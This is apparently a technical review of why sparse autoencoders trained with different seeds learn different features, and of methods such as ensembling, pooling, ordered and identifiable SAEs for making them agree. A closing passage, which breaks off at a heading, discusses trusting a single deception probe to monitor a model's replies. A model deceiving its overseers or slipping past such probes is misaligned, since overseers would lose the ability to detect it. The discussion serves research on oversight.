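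TopK also did better in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, but that test has a different weakness. They generated data from 16 known vectors, with three active in each example, and trained SAEs with exactly 16 features. The learned vectors had an average cosine with the true ones of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard SAE. But the strengths in these data came from a Gaussian distribution, so half of them were negative. The standard SAE uses a ReLU, which can't give a feature a negative strength, so it would have needed two opposite vectors for each true one, or 32 in all. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' accompanying proof keeps negative strengths, and if the one in the experiment did too, it avoided this problem. TopK also had the advantage of being given the correct number of active features. The test shows that TopK can recover the true vectors when its assumptions hold exactly,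 but it isn't a fair comparison of the two types.

ReLU SAEs are not always stable across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2, all with a ReLU and the same type of sparsity penalty. Features were similar across seeds when the SAEs learned to reconstruct the activations, but quite different when the SAEs only had to preserve the model's final predictions. They became similar again when the SAEs also had to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. The training target evidently matters as well as the activation function. A target that concerns only the output allows more solutions, as it did for steering vectors trained by gradient descent.

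Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a more extreme case outside language models. They trained ReLU SAEs with 512 features on 128-dimensional activations from small networks that solve equations from physics. The matched decoder vectors of different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.27, compared with 0.255 for two dictionaries of random vectors, so by this measure hardly any features reappeared.

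When Patil and colleagues instead compared where features were active, each feature had a counterpart in the other run whose activity correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86 on average. They explain the contrast by the few dimensions that the activations occupy, about three to six by their estimate, which allow many different sets of vectors to give much the same codes. Having so few dimensions also makes the high correlations weaker evidence of agreement, because some feature out of 512 will probably resemble any given one. Patil and colleagues give a chance level only for the decoder vectors. About 170 features were active at a typical point, so these codes are much less sparse than those of the language-model SAEs.

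### What the runs had in common

Paulo and Belrose used the same data in the same order for every run, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and Song and colleagues describe their runs as differing only in starting weights. All three sets of results therefore measure the effect of starting weights alone. Two people who train SAEs independently would rarely share their data order and might not share their data, so their features would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

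Ghosh and colleagues varied the data, but they compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on the full set, which changes the amount of data as well as its content. Training SAEs from the same starting weights on two separate samples of equal size would isolate the effect of content. Training them from the same starting weights on one sample shuffled in two ways would isolate the effect of order.

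Runs can also agree just because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had found many matching features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and some of those matches may come from the shared starting weights. An experiment on data order would need to repeat each comparison from several different starts and check how closely the features still resemble their starting vectors.

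## Why do sparse autoencoders disagree?

Two runs that differ only in their starting weights may end with different dictionaries because several dictionaries fit the data equally well. Or one dictionary may fit best, but training may fail to find it. Better training would make the runs agree only if a single best dictionary exists.

### When only one dictionary fits

The theory starts from an idealised case in which every activation is an exact sum of at most k vectors from a fixed dictionary, each multiplied by some strength. Nobody can recover the order or lengths of those vectors from the activations alone, because reordering the dictionary, or doubling a vector and halving its strengths, leaves the activations unchanged. The main requirement for recovering everything else is the spark condition, under which two different codes (lists of strengths) with at most k nonzero entries never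 give the same activation.

The dictionary (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1) violates this condition for k = 2. The first two vectors add up to (1, 1, 0), and so do the last two, so we can't tell from the activation (1, 1, 0) which pair is active. In general, the condition fails when some set of 2k or fewer vectors contains one that is a weighted sum of the others. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition in a space with at least 2k dimensions. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, well above the 128 required for an SAE with 64 active features.

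Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapt to SAEs. Suppose the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data are rich enough. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most k active features, is the true one up to order and scale.

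In the simplest case, k = 2, activations that use features a and b lie in one plane, and those that use a and c lie in another. These planes meet only along the line through a. If each plane contains enough points, many of those points must use the same pair of features in an alternative dictionary, so that pair must span the plane. An alternative dictionary with no more vectors than the original can cover all the planes only if it has a vector along each line where planes meet.

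"Rich enough" is a demanding requirement. One of Hillar and Sommer's versions uses k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features. That comes to 4 × 560 = 2,240 examples for 16 features with three active, and about 10¹⁸² for 16,384 features with 64 active. SAEs usually train on around a billion tokens. These example counts are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough.

The spark condition isn't necessary either. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular vectors, e₁ to e₅, and a sixth, v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The condition fails for k = 2 because v − e₁ equals e₃ + e₅. But the data still determine all six vectors if the features form a ring and only neighbours are active together: e₁ with e₂, e₂ with e₃, and so on round to v with e₁. In that case, e₃ and e₅ are never active together.

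Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that a little noise changes the recovered vectors only slightly, and that a dictionary with too many vectors can still contain most of the true ones. In the ring, where each feature belongs to two pairs, one extra vector can prevent the recovery of at most one of the six true vectors. The guarantee weakens quickly as features appear in more combinations, as they surely do in text.

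Real SAEs don't meet several of the theorem's conditions. A TopK SAE has exactly sparse codes by design, but a ReLU SAE has no fixed limit on the number of active features. Neither reconstructs activations perfectly, and the GPT-2 SAEs in the previous section left at least a tenth of the variance unexplained. Language-model activations also may not be sparse sums of elements from any fixed dictionary.

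Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards the conditions for a unique dictionary. They prove that its dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly and those data include every possible k-sparse code. However, no finite dataset can include every code, because feature strengths vary continuously. The theorem shows that a dictionary can be unique even when it has more directions than the space has dimensions, but it gives little reason to expect two real SAEs to agree.

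### What happens with known features

In the synthetic test described earlier, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE matched 16 known features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. The lower score is hardly better than chance. The activations had only eight dimensions, so even unrelated vectors are often fairly close, and a rough calculation suggests that two sets of 16 random vectors would match at about 0.6.

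Song and colleagues then gave TopK SAEs the wrong number of features. With 160 features for 80 true ones, the average cosine with the truth was 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77. They attribute this to the surplus, which lets an SAE learn several good versions of one true feature, so different runs learn different versions. However, the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 of the 160 features, while the comparison between runs uses them all. If the best 80 matched at 0.95 between runs and the other 80 at 0.59, the average would be 0.77 even though the runs agreed closely on the best ones.

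When the SAEs had 80 features for 800 true ones, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. A similar experiment with 20-dimensional activations gave 0.74 and 0.62, compared with roughly 0.67 and 0.53 expected for random vectors. An SAE that is far too small seems to learn only a little that is reproducible.

Uneven frequencies make this worse for rare features. Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into ten groups and made some groups much more common than others. The number of SAE features that went to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. The SAEs also recovered common groups more accurately. If real SAEs also have too few features to represent everything in the activations, this could explain why rare features match so poorly between runs.

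### One dictionary, two codes

Even if two runs learned identical dictionaries, they could encode the same activation differently. For example, the dictionary from the first section contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, but it is also the first plus the third. Both codes are exact and have two active features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same reconstruction error with either. A penalty on total strength would favor the second code, whose strengths add up to 2 rather than 2.4. This may partly explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones.

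*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) generalises the example. It constructs a dictionary for which any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes. The proof doesn't show that real SAEs learn such dictionaries, and the constructed one is extreme because all its vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The proof also allows the replacement to be any continuous function, while an ordinary SAE's encoder is a single linear layer followed by a rule such as TopK.

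A stronger requirement than the spark condition rules out this ambiguity. A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property if, for every sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where δ is a number below 1. In other words, a code and the activation it produces have similar lengths. Suppose this holds for codes with up to 2k active features, and two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct an activation to within an error of ε. Their difference has at most 2k active features, and D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε, so z − z′ has a length of at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). In the three-vector example, the difference between the codes is (0.6, 0.8, −1). Its length is 1.41, but D turns it into zero, so no δ below 1 works.

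Nobody can check this property for every combination of features in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations formed by pooling the active features of two codes from the data. This requirement is the approximate restricted isometry condition. Combinations that never occur don't matter, as in the ring of six vectors. If two SAEs both satisfy the condition, reconstruct almost every activation to within a small error, and use varied enough feature combinations and strengths, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the remaining disagreement vanishes as the error goes to zero. Formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean later exposed a gap, so Nelson and colleagues made the assumption about feature strengths stricter.

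The errors of real SAEs are too large for this bound to guarantee much. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so a typical ε is about 0.41. Even with δ = 0 and identical dictionaries, the bound would allow two codes to differ by 0.81, almost the length of the activation.

The codes differed considerably. The SAEs' dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between their active features was only 0.40. This overlap is the number of matched features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. At 0.40, about 23 of the 40 active features agreed on a typical token. Features without a good match in the other dictionary must account for part of the disagreement.

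Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, to separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's. This algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet accounted for. On synthetic data, SAEs that allow negative strengths had dictionaries with an average cosine of 0.94, but their encoders' codes overlapped by only 0.49. Matching pursuit on the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.91, so the low overlap here came from the encoders.

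On Pythia, the TopK dictionaries had an overlap of 0.35 with matching pursuit, slightly lower than with the encoders. This suggests real ambiguity in the codes or differences between the dictionaries, though matching pursuit can also choose poorly.

### The same subspace from different vectors

Two runs can also learn different vectors that span the same subspace, like the two pairs in the earlier example, which span the same plane but are rotated 45 degrees from each other. Researchers call this basis ambiguity. It remains only if neither pair represents the data more sparsely. If most activations lay along the vectors of one pair, that pair would need only one active feature to represent each of them, while the other would need two.

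In more dimensions, the two sets can look unrelated. Suppose one run learns the four coordinate axes of a four-dimensional subspace, and another learns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature would pass the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They compared equal-sized sets of stable and unstable features by effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set's vectors fill. Unstable features filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and stable ones filled about 80%. The leading dimensions of one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

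Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to identify one run's unstable features from their decoder vectors alone, and it worked almost as well on another run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features it finds, was around 0.7 on both runs. This further suggests that unstable features occupy much the same region in every run.

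But a region of 450 to 500 effective dimensions is "low-rank" only compared with the stable features. Different runs could be using different bases for that region, but it is equally possible that one run has features another lacks. The overlap between runs would be more convincing with a baseline for how much any two sets of decoder vectors overlap just because they fit the same activations.

### A synthetic model with a shared plane

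To test whether basis ambiguity could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. Across TopK SAEs with different seeds, the 80 general features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. The features in the shared plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

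That figure is surprisingly low if runs differ only in which vectors they learn within the plane. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees on either side, so a random vector in the plane would match a given one with probability 0.25. Eight random vectors would include a match 90% of the time, and four evenly spaced vectors would match every direction in the plane. Either each run learned very few features in the plane, or the learned features also pointed partly out of it. The second explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' weaker finding that the subspaces spanned by these features were more alike across seeds than expected by chance.

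Another test shows that the data contained information about the true vectors, but the SAE's training criterion didn't reward finding them. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of all the other features, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were considerably closer to the true vectors than the SAE's own features were. But when the researchers put these centres into the decoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve.

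### Concepts that form curves

Basis ambiguity requires subspaces where no particular vectors stand out, and curved concepts could produce them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, colours and dates in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE can represent such a shape by capture, where a few features span the whole subspace and are active at every point, or by tiling, where many features each cover a small part of the shape.

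Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different starting weights could learn different sets of features that are equally valid. For example, if data points are spread evenly around a circle, four feature vectors at right angles can reconstruct every point with at most two features active. Rotating all four vectors by the same angle works equally well. An SAE could also divide the circle into 12 or 20 arcs, starting anywhere, and use one feature for each arc.

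Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the model. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the concept's shape the features reconstructed. Reconstruction kept improving well after the features outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupied, so the SAEs had not captured it compactly. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of overlapping local and shared features instead, which they call dilution. When the concept was years, many features responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

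Their synthetic data suggest that dilution grows with the number of active features. They built activations from curves, spheres and other known shapes, and capture was best with about four active features. With many more, several redundant features were active at each point. This fits other studies, which found that seeds agree less when more features are active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme drop, from 64% of features stable with 64 active to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

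Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain the instability, but they don't compare seeds. A test could check whether features for dates and colours are less stable than equally common features for concepts that don't lie on a curve. Many unstable features in GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, which don't obviously lie on a curve.

### Poor optima and short training

Synthetic data also show that SAEs can fail to find a good dictionary even when one exists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which each SAE had the right size and sparsity. The 100-dimensional activations were built from 3,200 random vectors, with about 20 active at a time.

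Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true vectors. In one of the two versions of the data, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. The true dictionary was therefore learnable, but the other three types learned worse ones.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a different kind of failure in 200 fits to synthetic data. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the full dictionary. The learned vectors typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true one, and about ten times too many features were active. These results don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which covers only dictionaries that reconstruct the data with codes as sparse as the true ones.

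Short training is probably a smaller cause of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues found that features take longer to settle than reconstruction does, so an SAE can look fully trained before its features have settled. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, unstable features remained even after the longest training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training improved stability with 64 or 128 active features, but with 256, stability stayed near zero up to a billion tokens.

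Basis ambiguity is a plausible but unproven explanation for the features that remain unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues use a synthetic model to show that features in a shared plane can be unstable, but they built that plane into the model. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. It also doesn't show how common such subspaces are, or rule out that real runs stop at optima of different quality. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining instability in their modified SAEs to optimisation.

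A more direct test would be to take an unstable feature from one run and check whether a few features from another run, active on the same tokens, add up to it. If they do, the second run has represented the same thing with different vectors; if they don't, it has probably missed the feature. Paulo and Belrose's feature for country names in Supreme Court citations would be a good first case.

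## Can sparse-autoencoder features be made reproducible?

Directions from several probes are simple to average because each run returns one vector for the same concept. But two SAEs order their features differently, so averaging their dictionaries entry by entry would mix unrelated vectors.

Matching features before averaging them solves only part of the problem. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, their average has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them. For a pair with a cosine of 0.95, that is 0.99, and the average is probably a slightly better estimate of whatever both runs learned. But one-to-one matching also pairs unrelated features. For example, it paired Paulo and Belrose's country-name feature with an unrelated one, at a cosine of 0.10. Their average would not represent either feature, even though it would have a cosine of 0.74 with each.

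Researchers have therefore tried combining runs without averaging vectors, or changing the training to reduce the number of solutions a run can reach.

### Averaging the reconstructions

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average what the SAEs produce and leave the dictionaries alone. They train J SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, give each the same activation x, and take the mean of the J reconstructions. If run j has decoder Wⱼ, code fⱼ and constant bⱼ, the mean is

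(1/J) Σ(Wⱼfⱼ + bⱼ) = [W₁ … W_J](f₁/J, …, f_J/J) + b̄,

where [W₁ … W_J] is all the dictionaries side by side and b̄ is the mean of the constants. The ensemble is therefore one SAE with J times as many features, and each feature keeps its vector but has its strength divided by J. For example, suppose one SAE rebuilds (3, 4) as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), and another as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). The average rebuilds it from all three vectors, with strengths of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.

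Averaging improves the reconstruction for the same reason it improves noisy directions. Part of the error is common to all runs and part is specific to the seed, and averaging J runs divides the seed-specific part by J.

Gadgil and colleagues also tried boosting, which trains SAEs one after another. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, each later one learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the ensemble adds up their outputs. They compared ensembles of eight with a single SAE and with a larger SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble. To measure agreement, they took each feature in one run, found its highest cosine similarity with any feature in four other runs, and averaged these values.

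| Model and measure | One SAE | Eight averaged | Eight boosted | One larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L, explained variance | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| GELU-1L, agreement | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M, explained variance | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Pythia-160M, agreement | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| Gemma 2-2B, explained variance | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.948 |
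| Gemma 2-2B, agreement | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

The drop in squared error from averaging eight SAEs suggests that the seed-specific share of a single SAE's error is about 18% for GELU-1L (a tiny one-layer model), 29% for Pythia and 77% for Gemma. Adding more SAEs to the Pythia average would therefore hardly improve it.

The gain in agreement from averaging is smaller than it seems. Averaging doesn't change the feature vectors, so it can't have made them more reproducible. It only adds candidate matches, because each feature is now compared with those in 32 other SAEs instead of four. Boosting barely changes agreement.

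Ensembles agree far better than the larger SAE, but that comparison may overstate their advantage. The larger SAE's average cosine of 0.204 is close to the value of about 0.18 expected for the best match among 200,000 random vectors in Pythia's 768 dimensions, which suggests that most of its features had hardly been trained.

An averaged ensemble also contains several copies of every common feature, which helps when a researcher needs one good feature for a concept. On Gemma, the ensemble's best feature classified the sentiment of product reviews with 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for the best feature from one SAE. But the copies reduce accuracy when the researcher picks several features. With the best five features on Pythia-70M, the ensemble recognised programming languages with 73% accuracy, compared with 81% for one SAE, probably because the ensemble's five were near-duplicates.

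Removing a concept with an averaged ensemble is harder still. In one benchmark, the researcher deletes the features most associated with a concept and checks whether this harms a probe for that concept more than other probes. Averaging lowered the score from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia-160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma. This is probably because, by the formula above, if all eight SAEs have a version of a feature, deleting one version removes only about an eighth of the feature's contribution. Boosting avoids this problem and scored slightly higher than a single SAE on both models.

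Both kinds of ensemble take much longer to train than a single SAE. On one GPU, one Gemma SAE took 11 hours, eight SAEs for averaging took almost four days, and eight for boosting took more than five. Eight GPUs could train the SAEs for averaging in parallel, but boosted SAEs have to be trained one after another.

### Keeping the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also pool features from many runs, but they remove the duplicates and discard most of the rest. They go through the features of their GPT-2 SAEs one by one and add a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs and use the 16,384 that reappear most often as the starting dictionary of a new SAE. They train this SAE on about two million tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary run.

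This method doesn't average vectors either. The first version of a feature to enter the pool represents all the others, so the result depends somewhat on the order of the runs. For example, with three vectors in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the pool keeps the ones at 0 and 80 if the vector at 0 comes first, but keeps only the one at 40 if that comes first.

After the brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs was enough. For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the pooled features that reappear least. It reconstructed worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same two million tokens.

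The benchmark results were mixed, and none of the changes was large. Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average score for the features' explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two concept-removal tests fell, one from 0.269 to 0.258 and the other from 0.107 to 0.090.

Training also undid some of the selection. Every chosen feature initially reappeared in roughly 30% of runs or more, but during training some moved to directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that such directions can be useful for reconstruction and are not just random artefacts. Longer training would probably move more features away from their starting directions in the pool.

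The improvement in stability is partly built in, because the method selects features by how often they turn up in ordinary runs and is then judged by the same measure. A stricter test would split the 96 source runs in half, build a dictionary from each half, and match the two dictionaries. Selecting by recurrence also discards any feature that appeared in only one run, however clear its meaning.

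### Changing the loss

Pooling needs many runs, so getting reproducible features from a single run would take less compute. Gerasimov and colleagues found two simple changes that improved stability but made reconstruction worse. The first gives more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, where they suspect many unstable features lie. This change substantially reduced explained variance.

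The second, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity. With 64 active features, 72% of its features were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Explained variance was only slightly lower (0.876 versus 0.892), so the gain in stability seems worth the loss.

Nelson and colleagues make three changes, and call the result an identifiable SAE because their theorem about when codes must agree motivates it:

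- **Negative strengths.** The encoder keeps the k strengths that are largest in absolute value, whatever their sign. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two features to represent a direction and its opposite, while this one needs a single feature.
- **A penalty on overlap.** For each input, training takes the 2k features with the largest strengths and penalises the squared cosines between them, so features that compete to explain the same input become closer to perpendicular.
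- **A better encoder.** The encoder revises its code over five steps, where an ordinary one computes it in a single step.

The SAEs had 4,096 features and were trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with different seeds for both the starting weights and the training. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. Overlap of codes is again the share of active features that two runs have in common.

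| SAE | Squared error | Cosine of matched features | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative strengths produces nearly all of the gain in agreement but raises error by 7%. The version with all three changes reconstructs best but has the lowest agreement, slightly below that of the TopK SAE it was meant to improve on. On the image model DINOv2, matched features also agreed best with negative strengths alone and least with all three changes.

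The results look much better on synthetic data built from 4,096 random vectors, where the average cosine between runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for the complete version. However, half of the strengths in these data are negative, which puts the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage it may not have on real activations.

More agreement didn't make the features more useful for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK scored 0.381 on that test, compared with 0.330 for the version with negative strengths and 0.293 for the complete version. Nelson and colleagues point out that the test may favour TopK because it removes a feature by setting its strength to zero. In a TopK SAE, zero clearly means that the concept is absent, but its meaning is less clear when strengths can also be negative.

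### Putting the features in order

If training gave each position in the dictionary a fixed role, researchers could compare different runs entry by entry. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) tries to achieve this by requiring the SAE to reconstruct each activation from its first feature alone, from its first two, from its first three, and so on. The loss is a weighted sum of all these reconstruction errors. Earlier features contribute to more of the reconstructions, so training should put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this for only a handful of nested groups and don't set the order within each group.

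An ordered loss can also determine which vectors represent a subspace. Many pairs of vectors span the same plane, but if activations vary most along one line in it, the error is smallest when the first feature lies along that line. If activations vary equally in every direction in the plane, the ordering doesn't favor any pair.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under conditions like those for a unique dictionary, the ordered loss recovers the true features from most to least common. The proof assumes that the loss ranks features by frequency, but it doesn't always. Suppose one feature is active on 20% of inputs with strength 1, and a second, perpendicular to it, is active on another 10% with strength 3. Putting the common feature first leaves an average squared error of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 at the first step, while putting the rare one first leaves 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the loss ranks the rare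 feature first.

In a synthetic test with 100 known features, the ordered SAE's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for a standard SAE. The ordered SAE also reconstructed the data better, which surprised Wang and colleagues, so they ran another test modelled on Song and colleagues' synthetic data. In that test, the ordered SAE recovered the features about as well as a TopK SAE but reconstructed the data less well.

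In ordered SAEs with 4,096 features trained on Gemma-2 2B, a feature's position in one run predicted its position in another fairly well, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Over the whole dictionary, however, matched features agreed less than in Matryoshka SAEs with similar reconstruction loss. Only the early features agreed better, and their advantage over one of the two Matryoshka versions disappeared as the comparison widened from the first 1,024 features to the first 2,048. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it disappeared after about the first 128.

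The Pythia experiments also compared SAEs trained on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between runs on the same collection. There is little other evidence on how agreement changes when both the text and the starting weights differ, and the drop seems modest for two collections of general web text.

### Tying the features to the data

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image models, require each feature's dictionary vector to lie in the convex hull of the data. The vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. If the activations were (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), a feature could be (1, 1) or (2, 1) but not (1, −1), even if the SAE could reconstruct just as well with it. Nelson and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues' finding that this restriction makes dictionaries from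 different runs more similar.

Archetypal SAEs were designed for images and may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstruction, so they left the method out of their comparison. That is only one group's attempt, and a better-tuned version might do well.

### A stable sum of features

Some uses of SAEs don't require each feature to be reproducible. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering vector for each of several layers by averaging the decoder vectors of selected features. It finds pairs of features in successive SAE layers that are active on the same prompt and whose decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.10, then keeps the 30 pairs that most distinguish prompts with the target behaviour from prompts without it. On Gemma-2-2B, this left 33 features over four layers,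 or about eight per vector.

When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew the example prompts with different seeds, the steering vectors and their effect on behaviour stayed essentially the same. This can happen even if the selected features change, because the average of the features can be much more reproducible than the list. Suppose two samples select ten features each and have seven in common. If all the features are perpendicular, the two averages have a cosine of 0.7. If every pair of different features has a cosine of 0.3, the averages have a cosine of 0.94, because the features that aren't shared still point partly the same way.

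The effect also depended little on the number of features averaged. Using 164 features instead of 33 changed the reduction in toxicity only from 0.229 to 0.244.

The experiments used the same SAEs throughout, taken from public collections, so they tested the effect of redrawing examples, not of retraining SAEs. Successful steering also doesn't show that the features are meaningful. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a random projection, steering still reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. In the other three combinations of model and task they tested, though, no setting of the random version worked without ruining the text.

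### Can runs agree on something arbitrary?

Runs return the same dictionary if they start from the same weights and train on the same data in the same order, but that doesn't make its features any more real. A constraint on training can have a similar effect less obviously. In the earlier example of activations spread evenly around a circle, requiring the first feature to lie along the first coordinate axis would make every run agree, even though the data don't favor that rotation over any other.

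The ordered loss could make different runs learn the same wrong features. Suppose two concepts point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 60% of activations contain both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second, always with strength 1. A first feature along (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 0.8, while a feature along (0.71, 0.71), a blend of the two concepts, leaves at most 0.4. If the loss gives enough weight to the first feature, every run will learn the blend. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a badly chosen order can suppress equally valid alternatives.

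SAEs can agree for reasons that have little to do with finding the right features. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordered SAEs that started from the same weights but trained on different text collections had an average matched cosine of about 0.8 and almost exactly the same feature order. They suspect this is because the later features, which appear in few of the partial reconstructions, barely moved from their starting values.

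In the synthetic test, the standard SAEs had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features. If errors had been independent across runs, the cosine between runs would have been around 0.48² = 0.23, or somewhat more because matching picks the best partners. The runs must have shared many errors, so their agreement overstated how close they were to the true features.

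Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite. If a layer has one true dictionary, two runs that disagree can't both have found it, though both may have missed it even if they agree. Comparing SAEs with different constraints would be more informative than repeating runs with the same constraint. A feature that appeared in TopK, ordered and archetypal SAEs would be hard to attribute to any single constraint, although all three designs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed vectors.

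## How far can one direction be trusted in overseeing a model?

Suppose a developer scores every reply from a model with one deception probe, and staff read the replies that score highest. The developer could be relying on any of three claims:

- The probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones on the kinds of input the developer has tested.
- It will also do so on new kinds of input.
- Its direction is the model's own representation of deception.

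One training run can be enough to trust a probe on the kinds of inputs it was tested on. Its weights are fixed once training ends, so its AUROC on held-out replies doesn't depend on how a probe trained with another seed would have done. The test does need enough correctly labelled replies. A probe that raises no false alarms on 300 honest replies could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a probe with that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Training with other seeds shows whether the recipe would work as well next time, which matters to a developer who retrains the probe for every new model.

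Comparing probes trained with different seeds can reveal errors on new inputs even without labels. If two probes give opposite results on 10% of new replies, one of them is wrong on each of those replies. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, so at least one probe is wrong on 5% or more of the new replies. Agreement doesn't show that the probes are right, because probes trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

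Comparing seeds can also give evidence against the claim that a direction is how the model represents a concept. If runs return nearly perpendicular directions, at most one of them can be the one the model uses. But a direction may recur in every run because of a penalty or a mixture in the examples, so supporting the claim takes causal evidence. Even that can mislead. Hundreds of perpendicular vectors made one small model write code, and they can't all be how it normally represents code.

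### Two probes that agree on every test

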